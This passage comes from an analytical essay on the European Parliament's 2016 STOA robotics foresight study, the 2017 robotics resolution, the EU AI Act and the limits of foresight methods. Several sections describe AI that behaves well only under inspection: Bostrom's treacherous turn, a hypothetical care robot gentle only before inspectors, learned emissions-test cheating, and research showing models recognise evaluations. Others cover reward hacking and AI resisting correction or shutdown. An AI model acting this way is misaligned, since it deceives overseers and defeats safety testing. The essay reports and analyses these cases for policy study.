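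Employment shows the difference most clearly. The study called job losses "unsurprising" and treated them as a problem of income rather than power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) made them the main step towards a gradual loss of control, in which displaced workers lose their independence and eventually cannot pay for what they need to survive. Much of the remedy would lie in how society introduces AI and looks after people's needs, which is familiar work for the Parliament's employment committee.

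The same is true of the robot tax. Wages have made up about 60% of national income in the United States for more than a century. A 40% tax on wages would then collect 24% of national income, but only 6% if wages shrank to 15% of national income. A tax on robots could fill the gap. In the STOA workshops, the robot tax was a way to replace lost revenue. In Kulveit and colleagues' view, it would also change whom the government depends on. They point to states that live on oil revenue, which need little from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. They still consider taxes on AI profits useful, but regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps.

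The study did find the beginning of a long-term danger. It described how people might give up good care in small steps that each made sense. But a country with care homes where residents are lonely can still vote to improve them, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with the loss of the ability to make such corrections.

Their scenario also broadens the usual meaning of losing control. Every machine in it might have a working off switch, but people would depend on the machines too much to leave them off for long, just as a city's engineers know how to turn off the electricity but the city could not manage without it for a month.

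It is far from certain that people would let things go so far. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in gradual accounts such as this one, feedback only makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious conflict or resistance. Jedlička argues that people have always interpreted new technologies, organised for and against them, and changed their course. People's expectations of AI may matter as much as its capabilities, just as a false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it.

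Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, arguing that the means people would use to resist, such as elections, strikes and public debate, would be under pressure at the same time. This explains how resistance could fail but doesn't show that it would, and Jedlička is right that any forecast should allow for resistance. In the care home, for example, residents complain, journalists visit and unions go on strike long before the last carer leaves. A parliament that commissions a study of what might go wrong is also a small part of this resistance.

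People could act in time only if they noticed that they were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring it, for instance by tracking how many major business decisions AI makes and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are. A care inspector could start more simply, by recording how many minutes a day each resident spends with another person and whether that number falls after the robots arrive.

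## What did the 2017 robotics resolution take from the study, and what did it say about advanced AI?

MEPs acknowledged STOA twice in the resolution of February 2017. They listed the study among the documents they had considered, and they credited the Scientific Foresight Unit with helping to draw up the annexed Charter on Robotics. The credit is in recital W, one of the lettered paragraphs that give the reasons for the resolution. Neither acknowledgement was in the committee's final report, so members added both at the last stage.

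The charter was the unit's clearest contribution, but it did not come from the published study. *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016) already included almost all of it on 31 May, the day before the study appeared. Members later made only small changes, such as adding self-determination to the values that designers should respect. The unit's staff therefore probably helped mostly while Delvaux was writing her draft.

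The charter has four parts. A code for robotics engineers sets out four principles familiar from medical ethics: act in people's interests, do no harm, respect their free choices and share the benefits fairly. A second code tells research ethics committees how to review experiments with robots. The last two parts, called "licences", are lists of rules, one for designers and one for users. For example, designers should make sure people can recognise a robot as a robot, and users may not turn one into a weapon.

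Two of the charter's ideas concern control. It says designers should build in "kill switches" and program robots to identify which of their actions they can undo, and how. The European Parliament calls this reversibility "a necessary condition of controllability". A warehouse robot can retrieve a box it has put on the wrong shelf, but a pump cannot take back a drug it has injected. The charter has no rule for actions that can't be undone, though a careful designer might make the pump require a nurse's confirmation first. Both ideas also assume that the machine will not stop people from using the switch or the undo command. The charter's code for engineers is voluntary.

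### Three shared phrases

The study, Delvaux's draft and the resolution have some wording in common. Three phrases from the study had different fates.

| Phrase | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| "Soft impacts" | Yes | No |
| Empowerment "nuanced by a set of tensions or risks" | Yes | Yes |
| A different "balance between generations" | No | Yes |

"Soft impacts" is the most distinctive of the three, because few people outside Swierstra's field use the term. Delvaux applied it to human dignity, writing that such effects might be hard to estimate but lawmakers would still have to consider them if robots replaced human care. Her use is closer to Swierstra's meaning than to the study's footnote about health, safety and the environment. She may have picked up the term from STOA's concept paper of January 2015 or from the workshops.

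Members of the Legal Affairs Committee proposed eight amendments to this recital, and the final version, recital O, omits the term. In it, MEPs say that engineers can and should design robots and AI to preserve people's dignity and autonomy, which is a more confident claim than Delvaux's. Even if an engineer designs a care robot that treats patients with respect, the care home that buys it can still dismiss half its carers.

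The phrase about tensions introduces a list of values that robots might put at risk, such as safety, privacy and dignity. MEPs kept the phrase and lengthened the list. The phrase's appearance in both texts doesn't establish which borrowed from the other. A committee opinion from October 2016 dates the study to May, so a nearly finished version probably existed when Delvaux completed her draft, and she could have seen it as the panel's lead member for the study. But the phrase could also have passed from her draft to the study, or both texts could have taken it from an earlier note.

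The remark about generations is better evidence of borrowing from the study, because it entered the procedure later. It comes from the opinion that the Parliament's environment and health committee adopted on 13 October 2016. The Parliament's staff had left this committee off their list of recommended readers. An earlier version of the passage, without the remark, appears in a 21 September amendment by the Greek MEP Notis Marias, who wanted to call longer lives an achievement rather than a challenge, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Notis MARIAS related to 2015/2103(INL)*. The opinion also defines cyber-physical systems as "technical systems of network computers, robots, and artificial intelligence", which is nearly the study's own definition.

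### A citation that repeated a mistake

The most precise citation of the study is in the Internal Market Committee's opinion, which is included in the European Parliament's committee report. Citing page 37 of the study's first annex, the committee wrote that the digital transformation of European manufacturing could add €1.25 trillion of value in 2025. It repeated the study's mistake of treating a ten-year total as a single year's gain.

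Members had a chance to notice the mistake. Parltrack, an independent website that follows the Parliament's work, lists several amendments to the sentence that contained it. One kept the €1.25 trillion figure and the page reference, and added that robots also affect employment. The figure was still in the opinion when the committee adopted it by 35 votes to 1, with one abstention, but it did not reach the resolution. Most members would have had no reason to check a number from a study that their own Parliament had published, so a mistake in such a study can spread further than one in a consultant's brochure.

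### Ideas that got as far as the committees

The committees' opinions contain more of the study's thinking than the resolution does. Ádám Kósa, who had chaired STOA's 2015 workshop on robots and disability, drafted the Employment Committee's opinion. The committee warned that implants could give some people extraordinary abilities and so change the meaning of "disability", a term the study had singled out. It also insisted that nobody should be disadvantaged in employment, health care or social security for refusing an implant.

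The environment and health committee wanted to stop insurers from using health data to discriminate in their prices. This would have addressed part of the problem in the health scenario, where patients pay more if they switch off a robot. For example, if the robot's records showed that a woman had turned it off on 40 nights last year, her insurer could not have used them to justify a premium increase that a court regarded as discriminatory.

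MEPs adopted neither rule in the resolution. They kept a general remark that cyber-physical systems may change people's ideas about the healthy human body, and a call for equal access to such technology. In a recital, the Legal Affairs Committee proposed examining a robot tax, another subject of the workshops, as a way to pay for retraining workers, but the full Parliament removed the recital.

These resemblances do not prove that the members took the ideas from the study. Kósa had been working on disability and technology before it appeared, and other people were already discussing a robot tax. But the opinions show that some members were thinking about the same unusual questions as the workshop participants. These questions were the first to be dropped when the committees' texts were combined into one resolution.

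### From "a few decades" to "the long-term"

On advanced AI, Delvaux went well beyond the study, which does not discuss machines that surpass people in general ability. She wrote in recital I of her draft that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". She warned that if people did not prepare for this, they might find it hard to control what they had created, and perhaps also to stay in charge of their own destiny and "to ensure the survival of the species".

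Recital P of the resolution keeps only the first idea, that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity, and gives a vaguer timeframe, "in the long-term". It does not mention control or survival.

The Legal Affairs Committee made this change between October 2016 and its vote on 12 January 2017. Its members had proposed more than 380 amendments to the draft, the first 132 of which are in the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), dated 26 October. Five of them concerned recital I. Marias wanted to say that AI might surpass people "to some degree". Another amendment, which Parltrack also records, would have called for monitoring AI closely rather than preparing for it, and moved the danger to "some future point". Both amendments would have kept the warning about survival.

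A third amendment would apparently have deleted the whole recital. A fourth may be the source of the new wording, because its changes began at the words "within the space of a few decades", where the final version also departs from Delvaux's.

Parltrack lists no reasons for these amendments, but the committee's other cuts suggest that members wanted a more sober text, with fewer claims about boundless prosperity or extinction. They removed Delvaux's statement that robots and AI offered "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term, and her aside about robots becoming self-aware. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal, also wanted to delete the opening recital about Frankenstein's monster and the Golem, as Parltrack's *Activities of Kaja KALLAS related to 2015/2103(INL)* shows, but it survived.

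Doubt about the danger may have prompted some amendments, but it does not explain everyone's. Marias, who wanted to soften recital I, also asked the committee to mention that scholars such as the physicist Stephen Hawking had objected to the development of AI. The committee did not add this.

The cut made the recital less alarming but also less useful, since a member who read only recital P in 2017 could have taken it as good news. A calculator surpasses people at arithmetic without threatening anyone, but Delvaux had explained that people might not be able to control a machine that surpassed them more generally.

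### Weaker warning, stronger requests

Delvaux's draft contained a warning about human survival but asked for little that would address it. The resolution is almost the reverse.

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| When AI might surpass people | Within a few decades | In the long term |
| What might follow | Loss of control, perhaps extinction | Nothing stated |
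| Human control | Kill switches in the charter | The same, and a demand for control "at all times" |
| Research on risks | Short-term checks on results | Research on long-term risks and opportunities |
| Robots more autonomous than anyone could then predict | The Commission should update the law in time | No request |

In paragraph 3, MEPs considered it essential to guarantee "that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". The wording comes unchanged from amendment 161 in the Legal Affairs Committee. Other committees wanted something similar, including the Civil Liberties Committee, which asked, by 47 votes to none with two abstentions, for a principle that robots and AI must obey people and remain under their control. The committee mentioned machines that might evolve "to self-modify", a worry that had appeared in the study a few months earlier.

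Paragraph 3 does not specify who should have control or what they should be able to do, although it sounds absolute. If control means approving each action, the paragraph would forbid automatic emergency brakes in cars, which work because they act faster than the driver can. If it means that somebody can switch the system off or order a recall, nearly every machine in 2017 already complied. The rest of the paragraph is about robots complementing human abilities and children and old people becoming attached to them, so members were probably thinking more of care robots than of superhuman AI.

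The resolution is more exact about surgical robots. Under paragraph 33, a human surgeon makes the initial treatment plan and the final decision to carry it out, which is a rule a hospital can follow and an inspector can check.

In paragraph 7, MEPs called on the Commission and the member states to stimulate research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities". Under Amendment 164, the research would have covered long-term risks and "how they might be mitigated or avoided". The final version added opportunities and dropped mitigating or avoiding the risks. It still went further than Delvaux, who had asked only for research programmes with a way to check their results in the short term.

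The committee also considered Amendment 354, which proposed rules requiring an off switch in certain robots and AI systems, so that their producer or owner could stop them safely at any time. This was the most practical proposal about control in the procedure, because a law could have required manufacturers to prove that the switch worked before selling the product. MEPs did not include it among the options they asked the Commission to study, so the off switch remained only in the charter.

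Amendment 158 called for a law to protect the rights of advanced artificial beings, including "general artificial intelligences". They would have a right to exist, the law would set conditions for ending their existence, and any that became self-aware would have a right to self-determination. The committee rejected the idea. An AI system with a right to self-determination could hardly also be under human control at all times, which amendment 161 called for, so members could not have adopted both without deciding which took precedence.

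The Parliament's press release gives the final vote as 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, while the official summary gives 451 to 138. Both counts are weak evidence of MEPs' views on advanced AI, because they were voting on a long text that dealt mostly with liability, safety, data and jobs.

### Electronic persons and the critics

Most of the public argument was about a different item, the possible legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Delvaux had included it among several options for the Commission to examine. The status would resemble that of a company, which the law treats as a person that can own money and pay damages. A robot with this status might have a compensation fund, and people it injured could claim from it without showing which human was at fault.

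The option was attractive to manufacturers because Delvaux's draft would have allowed a limit on claims for damaged property. If a robot with a fund of €50,000 destroyed €80,000 of someone's goods, the owner would have lost €30,000, even if the manufacturer could have paid the full amount.

Nathalie Nevejans, a French legal scholar, argued against legal personality for robots in *European civil law rules in robotics*, the second study that the European Parliament published in 2016 for the Legal Affairs Committee. She considered it unhelpful and inappropriate. A company can be a legal person because people act for it, but a robot would have to act for itself. Nevejans argued that a machine with no consciousness, feelings or will of its own could not do so.

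A defender of electronic personhood could reply that a company has no feelings either, and that a robot also has an owner who could manage its fund. This is reasonable if the status is only a way to pay victims, but then the status adds little, since a law can require insurance or a fund without calling the robot a person. Nevejans's objection is stronger against the draft's wording, which gave electronic persons "specific rights and obligations", because rights could make a machine harder to switch off.

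As a compromise, MEPs kept electronic persons as an option "in the long run", but removed the reference to rights and described these persons only as responsible for making good the damage they cause. In paragraph 56 they added that, at least for now, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. In October 2020 MEPs went further, stating in a resolution on liability that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

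The British roboticist Alan Winfield thought the argument over personhood had drawn attention away from better parts of the text. In Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017), he called it a great shame that most reports of the committee's vote had put personhood in the headline. He thought the most important recommendation was the code of conduct, part of the charter that STOA's staff had helped to write. Under the code, designers should research and innovate responsibly, funding bodies should request a risk assessment with every proposal for robotics research, and people, not robots, are the responsible agents.

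His praise is fair when applied to the engineers' daily work. A student who has to list the ways her care robot could hurt someone will probably build a safer one. But the code has no procedure for deciding that a project is too dangerous to continue, except for experiments that go before an ethics committee.

### Loss of control in EU law today

In the AI Act of 2024, EU lawmakers returned to the concern that the committee had cut. Recital 110 lists risks from the most capable general-purpose AI models, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model might not do what people want and that people might be unable to correct it. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models.

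A recital is not binding on its own, but the Act also imposes duties on developers. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

On 10 July 2025, the Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in which independent experts explain how developers can meet these duties. Every company that follows its safety chapter must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and help in making weapons of mass destruction. The experts define loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Companies must consider, for example, whether a model might deceive its developers, evade their oversight or resist changes to its goals.

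The code's approach is much more workable than paragraph 3 of the resolution. MEPs wanted a guarantee of control at all times but named no test for it. Under the code, a company has to decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test the model against that limit and describe the results to the Commission's AI Office. A poor test can still miss a dangerous model, and a company may set its own limit too high, but regulators can at least examine what the company reports.

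Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and under its timetable the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

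There is no evidence that these rules trace back to Delvaux's recital I or to the STOA study. The Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, after such models had begun to spread, and in recital 110 they attribute the concern about control to "international approaches". The 2017 resolution would also have been awkward to copy, because MEPs had described a smart robot as a machine with at least some physical body, and most of the systems the new rules cover have none.

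## What could the method bring to light, and what could it not?

The scenario workshop of 18 February 2016 was the last good chance for people at the STOA workshops to bring a new concern into the stories. It is therefore fair to blame them for missing an idea only if a well-informed person could have read about it by then.

| Date | Work or event | Available to the workshop? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Yes |
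| 2014 | Müller and Bostrom's survey of AI experts | Yes |
| January 2015 | Open letter on AI research priorities | Yes |
| 27 January 2016 | DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo | Yes, by three weeks |
| 21 June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | No |
| 12 October 2016 | Official reports on AI in the United States and Britain | No |

### What people could have read by February 2016

Bostrom argued that a machine with almost any goal would have reasons to keep itself running and gather resources, because both help with most goals. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with harmful aims might behave well only while people can still correct it, so good behavior under observation would be very weak evidence that its aims are harmless.

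Vincent Müller and Bostrom had asked 549 people with some expertise in AI when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate among the 170 who replied was an even chance of this happening by some time between 2040 and 2050, within the foresight study's horizon. They put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three. The sample was weak, since fewer than a third replied and many were recruited from conferences on the theory of AI or on general AI, but the survey showed that more than one person shared the philosopher's worry.

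The open letter was the hardest to overlook. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published it, and Stephen Hawking and many leading AI researchers signed it. The accompanying paper on research priorities discussed liability for self-driving cars, privacy, jobs and autonomous weapons. Anyone who consulted it for help with the Legal Affairs Committee's questions would have found, a few pages later, a discussion of how people could keep control of much more capable systems.

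Between the two workshops, a paper reported that AlphaGo, a program by the Google-owned company DeepMind, had beaten the European Go champion by five games to none. Many people had thought such a win was at least ten years away. The result should have made a group planning for 2050 less confident that software would improve slowly, though it had no direct bearing on whether people could control AI.

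Many specialists thought the long-term worry was premature. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The participants could reasonably have agreed with him, but the question was discussed widely enough in public that they should have considered it. Delvaux, who followed the study for the panel, included the question in her draft in spring 2016.

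*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers from Google, OpenAI and two American universities, appeared three weeks after the study, which therefore cannot be faulted for omitting it. The paper would have suited the project well, because its running example was a cleaning robot. If engineers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own cameras.

### A topic made of machines

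The Parliament had chosen a topic defined by physical machines, which excluded AlphaGo because a person placed its stones on the board. This kept the discussion on things that can injure somebody, which suited a committee interested in liability. It also excluded the clearest examples of general ability, most of which were programs without bodies.

It explains less of the gap than it seems to, though. The cleaning robot has a body and still shows how a machine can satisfy its instructions while defeating their purpose. A workshop restricted to robots could have discussed this and then asked what would happen if the robot were much cleverer.

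Dividing the topic into seven fields probably did more harm. *Ethics of Emerging Technology* (Brey, 2017) recommends looking for ethical issues at three levels: the technology in general, the products people make with it, and the uses of those products. A briefing paper on farming or transport deals mainly with products and uses, but some problems come from the technology in general. For instance, engineers often train a learning system by giving it a score to raise and letting it find its own way to do so, whether it will later drive a tractor or assess a patient. Problems with this kind of training can arise in more than one field, so each expert could leave them to the other six.

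General ability also fell outside the fields the study covered. In February 2015 DeepMind had published a single program design that learned to play 49 different Atari video games from the screen image and the score. An eighth paper, on learning software itself, could have covered this result.

Most of the experts knew a good deal about particular machines, and people who build robots have good reasons to be cautious. In June 2015, several of the world's most advanced robots fell over in an American contest while trying to open doors or climb stairs. Rommetveit, Strand and colleagues, in *Making autonomy in robotics and law*, report that roboticists at their workshop thought policymakers and the public expected too much of robots, and that lawyers had to rely on roboticists as their main source on future research. Relying on roboticists is sensible for questions about robot hands, but a robot's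 failure to open a door is little evidence of how fast software will learn to plan.

The word "autonomy" caused confusion. Rommetveit and colleagues explain that lawyers and ethicists use it to mean people's capacity to decide for themselves, while roboticists use it for a machine that works without human intervention. The phrase "autonomous robot" may therefore make a lawyer think of rights and an engineer think of vacuum cleaners. Neither meaning directly suggests a machine that continues with its task when people try to correct it.

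### Stories without a worst case

As early as January 2015, Van Woensel and Vrščaj wrote that their six-step framework focused on the effects of technology on society, "including soft impacts". Attention to soft impacts made sense because Swierstra thought existing authorities already handled hard impacts fairly well.

But nobody was handling loss of control, and ethicists and safety engineers could each assume that it was the other group's job. It would plainly be bad, so an ethicist looking for moral ambiguity had little reason to study it. A safety engineer would probably have left it out of a risk assessment because nobody could calculate how likely it was.

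Stories of daily life also made it hard to show thousands of companies becoming dependent on the same software. They need a character to follow, such as a patient, a farmer or a factory worker, so they are better suited to showing how a camera changes a family. A writer could still have shown this dependence through a harbour official in 2048 who is ordered to switch off the AI that runs the port and finds that no one left on the staff knows how to unload a ship without it.

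The study's method also did not require estimates of probabilities or worst cases. Suppose one development is certain to make a million people slightly lonelier, and another has a 1% chance of killing a million people. The second may never come up in a discussion of what people find plausible, because it sounds far-fetched. But its expected toll is 10,000 deaths, which most people would consider at least as urgent as the loneliness. The 1% would be a guess, but leaving it out in effect treats the probability as zero.

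The STEEPED checklist covers the kinds of effect a technology might have, but not how bad an effect could get. A facilitator could have addressed this without numbers by asking what the worst outcome would be and whether anyone could undo it.

### The filter of existing law

The study's last step favoured concerns that existing law covered. Parliamentary staff could link a smart meter that leaked personal data to data protection law and an out-of-control milking machine to product liability law, but in 2016 they had no directive to link to an AI system that nobody could correct.

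A gap in the law could have been the study's most valuable finding, since a parliament needs to know where it has no rules. But the policy briefing listed existing laws for committees to revisit, so a concern with no law and no responsible committee was likely to end up in the ethics chapter or among the items beyond the reach of law, as the concern about super-smart cyborgs did. Each of these choices had a good administrative reason, but any of them could have screened out a concern about general-purpose AI.

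### A remark about cheating on tests

The method could come close to real events. The study mentioned, for example, that people might use cyber-physical systems to defeat official tests. In September 2015, shortly before the project began, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect when they were being tested in a laboratory. The software checked signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is running on rollers, and turned on the full pollution controls during a test. On the road it reduced them, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

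The choice of topic helped here, because a car run by software is a cyber-physical system. At the horizon scan, an expert on machine learning could have added that software might discover the same trick without a dishonest engineer programming it in.

A program learning to control an engine might gain points for saving fuel and lose many points if the car fails an emissions test. Suppose running cleanly uses 5% more fuel, and the car spends 300 hours a year on the road and 20 minutes in the test. A program that runs cleanly only during the test would pass and use less than 0.01% more fuel over the year. Without anyone asking for cheating, training would favour this program over one that always runs cleanly, provided it could tell the test from the road.

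Something similar had already happened in a computer simulation of evolution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes how the biologist Charles Ofria wanted to remove digital organisms whose mutations made them copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves during it. The story was little known before 2018, so the workshop can't be blamed for not using it, but a specialist might have mentioned it.

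At the envisioning workshop, the checklist would have supplied good questions: whether a machine could learn to recognise an inspection (technology), how the inspector would find out that it had (politics and law), and who is to blame if nobody intended the deception (ethics). A group that got this far would have been close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which the machine behaves well during the test because it has aims of its own.

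The study could easily have included a scenario in which, in 2045, a care robot handles an old woman gently whenever an inspector is in the room and hurries her roughly at other times, because its training rewarded speed and punished failed inspections. When she complains, the inspector believes 12 perfect inspection reports over a patient with a poor memory. This scenario would also concern soft impacts, since it involves trust and who is believed.

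Legal backcasting might have stopped too early. EU law had prohibited "defeat devices" in cars since 2007, so a lawyer could have found that rule and considered the problem solved, without asking whether it covered cheating that the software had learned on its own or whether any such rule existed for care robots.

The politicians would have been interested, because on 17 December 2015, two months before the scenario workshop, the Parliament had voted to set up a committee of inquiry into emissions cheating in the car industry.

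The study described people using a machine to deceive an inspector, but the idea was not developed further. Van Woensel and McCormack's August post on security does not mention it and instead discusses hackers, spying drones and military robots. Nobody went on to consider that a machine might deceive an inspector on its own.

Researchers have since found that AI models can often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources. Given one example of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored 92%.

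To cheat on a test, Volkswagen's software had to detect the laboratory and then run the engine differently. The experiment shows only that models have much of the ability to recognise a test. Even so, a regulator can no longer assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, and this makes every other safety test harder to interpret.

### What a risk table would have missed

The same choices that led participants to overlook general-purpose AI helped them notice effects that would be left out of a conventional risk table. For a care robot, such a table would list falls, infections, software faults and stolen data, each with a probability and a cost. It would not include the possibility that a carer no longer has a reason to enter the room, so a robot that caused none of the listed harms would be rated a success even if it had this effect.

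Nor could such a table cover changes in meaning, such as whether a cow with a steering implant still lives a natural life.

Dependence was the most valuable of these discoveries. An assessor who examines one product at a time would probably miss it, but the workshops began with how people live, which made the pattern easier to notice. In this respect, the method was better suited to detecting a gradual loss of human influence than a survey about when superhuman machines will arrive would have been.

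Some of these insights also apply to machines that the study left out. The question of how people should treat a robot that seems to have feelings now also arises with chatbots, which have no body but are available at any hour and always reply patiently.

### Nordmann's case for the present

Delvaux's group already had RoboLaw to help it write liability rules, and STOA's task was to look further ahead. The study's focus on civil law is still partly defensible, since the committee had asked about that subject and a long discussion of superintelligence would not have helped the group write those rules.

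The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann offers a deeper defence in *If and Then* (2007), which is about nanotechnology and schemes to enhance human beings. He objects to arguments that start with a mere possibility, lose sight of the doubt, and end with an urgent duty. One such argument would be that *if* machines ever read minds, *then* we must protect mental privacy now.

Nordmann has two main reasons for concern. Ethical attention is scarce, so discussing an implausible future leaves less time for real problems. And people who debate the ethics of a technology make it seem more credible, even when they oppose it. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) gives an example of misdirected attention. Ethicists were discussing brain implants that might expose people's thoughts, but paid little attention to the remote monitoring of patients, which was likely to change the relationship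 between patients, doctors and hospitals.

The STOA study does fairly well in this comparison because home monitoring was one of its main subjects. Nordmann also accepts imaginary futures as a way for a society to reflect on itself, as long as nobody mistakes them for forecasts. The scenarios about the meaning of "body" and "nature" served this purpose.

He would criticize the legal step more strongly. The study imagines a robot in 2050 and works back to laws that may need review now, which is very close to the argument he attacks. One of his examples is the proposal that, if machines gain ever more power to act, criminal codes must hold them responsible. The idea of electronic persons applies the same reasoning to civil law.

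Nordmann also disputes an argument Bostrom made in 2006 about human-level AI. Bostrom wrote that anyone who imagines a 2050 without it is making a big assumption that could prove false, and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann replies that not being sure something is impossible is a poor reason to take it seriously. He prefers the response to global warming, in which people first looked for evidence of a real trend and then for ways to slow it.

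By 2026, events had supported Bostrom's view. General-purpose AI now works on medical cases, writes software and carries out long tasks on its own, and the EU expects developers to assess the risk of losing control of it. These changes took ten years, less than a third of the period the study was meant to cover.

Nordmann's judgement could have been sensible even if it turned out wrong, so a better test is his own standard as it would have applied in early 2016. He says one way to recognise a reasonable extrapolation is to check whether the vision behind it is guiding research that already has funding. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, whose founders wanted to build general AI. In December 2015 OpenAI announced its launch with pledges of $1 billion and discussed human-level AI in its opening statement. General AI therefore met Nordmann's standard two months before the scenario workshop, while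 the "super smart, quick, strong cyborgs" that did get into the study didn't meet it.

The argument from scarce attention was also weaker here than it sounds, because Henshaw and Van Barneveld's paper took up 11 pages, and another of that length could have been added without changing the other seven. People who focus on near-term problems can also choose the wrong one. In 2016 care robots seemed realistic and general AI speculative, but ten years later general-purpose AI is in wide use and care robots are still uncommon.

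Excluding whatever seems unlikely is also a problem because how much preparation is worthwhile depends on the potential damage as well as the odds. A town that prepared only for probable events would build no defence against a flood expected once in 200 years.

Brey thinks that nobody can reliably know whether robots with superhuman intelligence will exist within 30 years, and that foresight tends to be better over one to five years. But he sees value in describing possible futures, because they can reveal risks and show what a development depends on. The Parliament gave up reliable prediction when it chose a 34-year horizon, so unpredictability would hardly justify excluding superhuman AI while including cyborgs.

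The technology assessment scholar Grunwald also responds to Nordmann. He accepts speculation if writers make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he would not call the result applied ethics. A short paper for STOA could have met Grunwald's condition by stating who expected human-level AI, on what evidence, and why people like Ng disagreed.

A parliament's omissions also have effects. Lösch, Böhle and colleagues (2019), in *Technology Assessment of Socio-Technical Futures*, argue that assessors should study imagined futures for their influence on the present. Every such future favours some options at the expense of others. If an official study pictures 2050 as a world of separate machines, each with a maker and an owner, its readers will naturally think first about liability. Nordmann, one of the paper's co-authors, feared that speculation would make a distant technology seem inevitable.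 Conversely, leaving out a technology under development can make it seem unimportant.

### Surveys, wild cards and red teams

STOA had other methods to choose from, and some would have raised the subject sooner.

| Method | What people do | What it might have added | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | Estimate dates and probabilities | A rough chance of human-level AI by 2050 | Depends on who is asked |
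| Wild card | Consider an unlikely event with large effects | General AI arriving early | May produce entertaining nonsense |
| Red team | Try to defeat a plan or safeguard | Machines that cheat on inspections | Needs something definite to attack |

A careful survey could use the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's estimates and reasons, and may then revise their own. As Brey explains, anonymity prevents forceful or famous people from dominating. The method would still fail if all the experts were roboticists. For this topic, the organisers would have needed AI researchers, including some who took the danger seriously and some who thought it absurd.

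Wild cards would have been the easiest addition. Halfway through the workshop, a facilitator might have handed out a card that read: "It is 2032. A program that costs one euro an hour can do any office job." Participants would only have had to work out what happened next to the care home, the tax system and the Parliament, whether or not they believed the scenario. A single card might have taken an hour of a one-day workshop.

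A red team is a group that plays the opponent. The staff could have asked three engineers to get a dangerous care robot through official approval. Within minutes, the engineers would probably have thought of programming the robot to detect an inspection and behave safely only while it lasted, since Volkswagen had recently been caught using similar software to pass emissions tests. Red teams are good at finding weaknesses in an existing rule or machine, but less useful for a technology that nobody can yet describe.

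Brey suggests starting with a value and looking for futures in which it is at stake. STOA started with machines and asked what they might affect. If it had started with a value such as "people can correct their mistakes", participants would have looked for machines in any field that made correction difficult, without having to forecast when those machines might arrive.

None of these methods guarantees success. Brey notes that nobody has thoroughly tested how reliable current foresight methods are. Without such tests, we cannot know how many false alarms the Parliament would have had to examine for each good warning.

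### How the unit changed its approach

The foresight unit soon tried a different way of finding topics. STOA's *Horizon scanning and analysis of techno-scientific trends* (2017) used data to search for popular subjects, which no longer had to fit one of seven fields. However, because a subject takes time to become popular, such data would have picked up the public argument about superintelligence in 2015 but missed a problem known only to a handful of researchers.

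Van Woensel later proposed ways to make foresight-based advice more trustworthy in *A Bias Radar for Responsible Policy-Making* (2020). According to the University of Oxford, the book explains how such advice can be impartial, transparent and based on evidence, and considers the biases of everyone involved in producing it. In 2021 the Parliament published guidelines for foresight-based policy analysis. In *Lieve Van Woensel on foresight* (2022), a podcast from SAPEA, a network of European science academies, she discussed how foresight can help advisers find their blind spots and trace a policy's indirect effects. In *Foresight in EU policy-making* (2024), she recommended decisions that can be adapted when events turn out differently.

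This improved on the claim that a checklist could ensure people explored every outcome. A check for bias might have shown that the 2016 experts came mostly from engineering, or that participants were agreeing with one another too easily. People in groups often agree too easily, and they also tend to underestimate how much the future will differ from the present.

It would have been less help with the scope of the study. The experts may have had no prejudice against general-purpose AI, but nobody had asked them about it, and even fair-minded experts write about the subject they are given.
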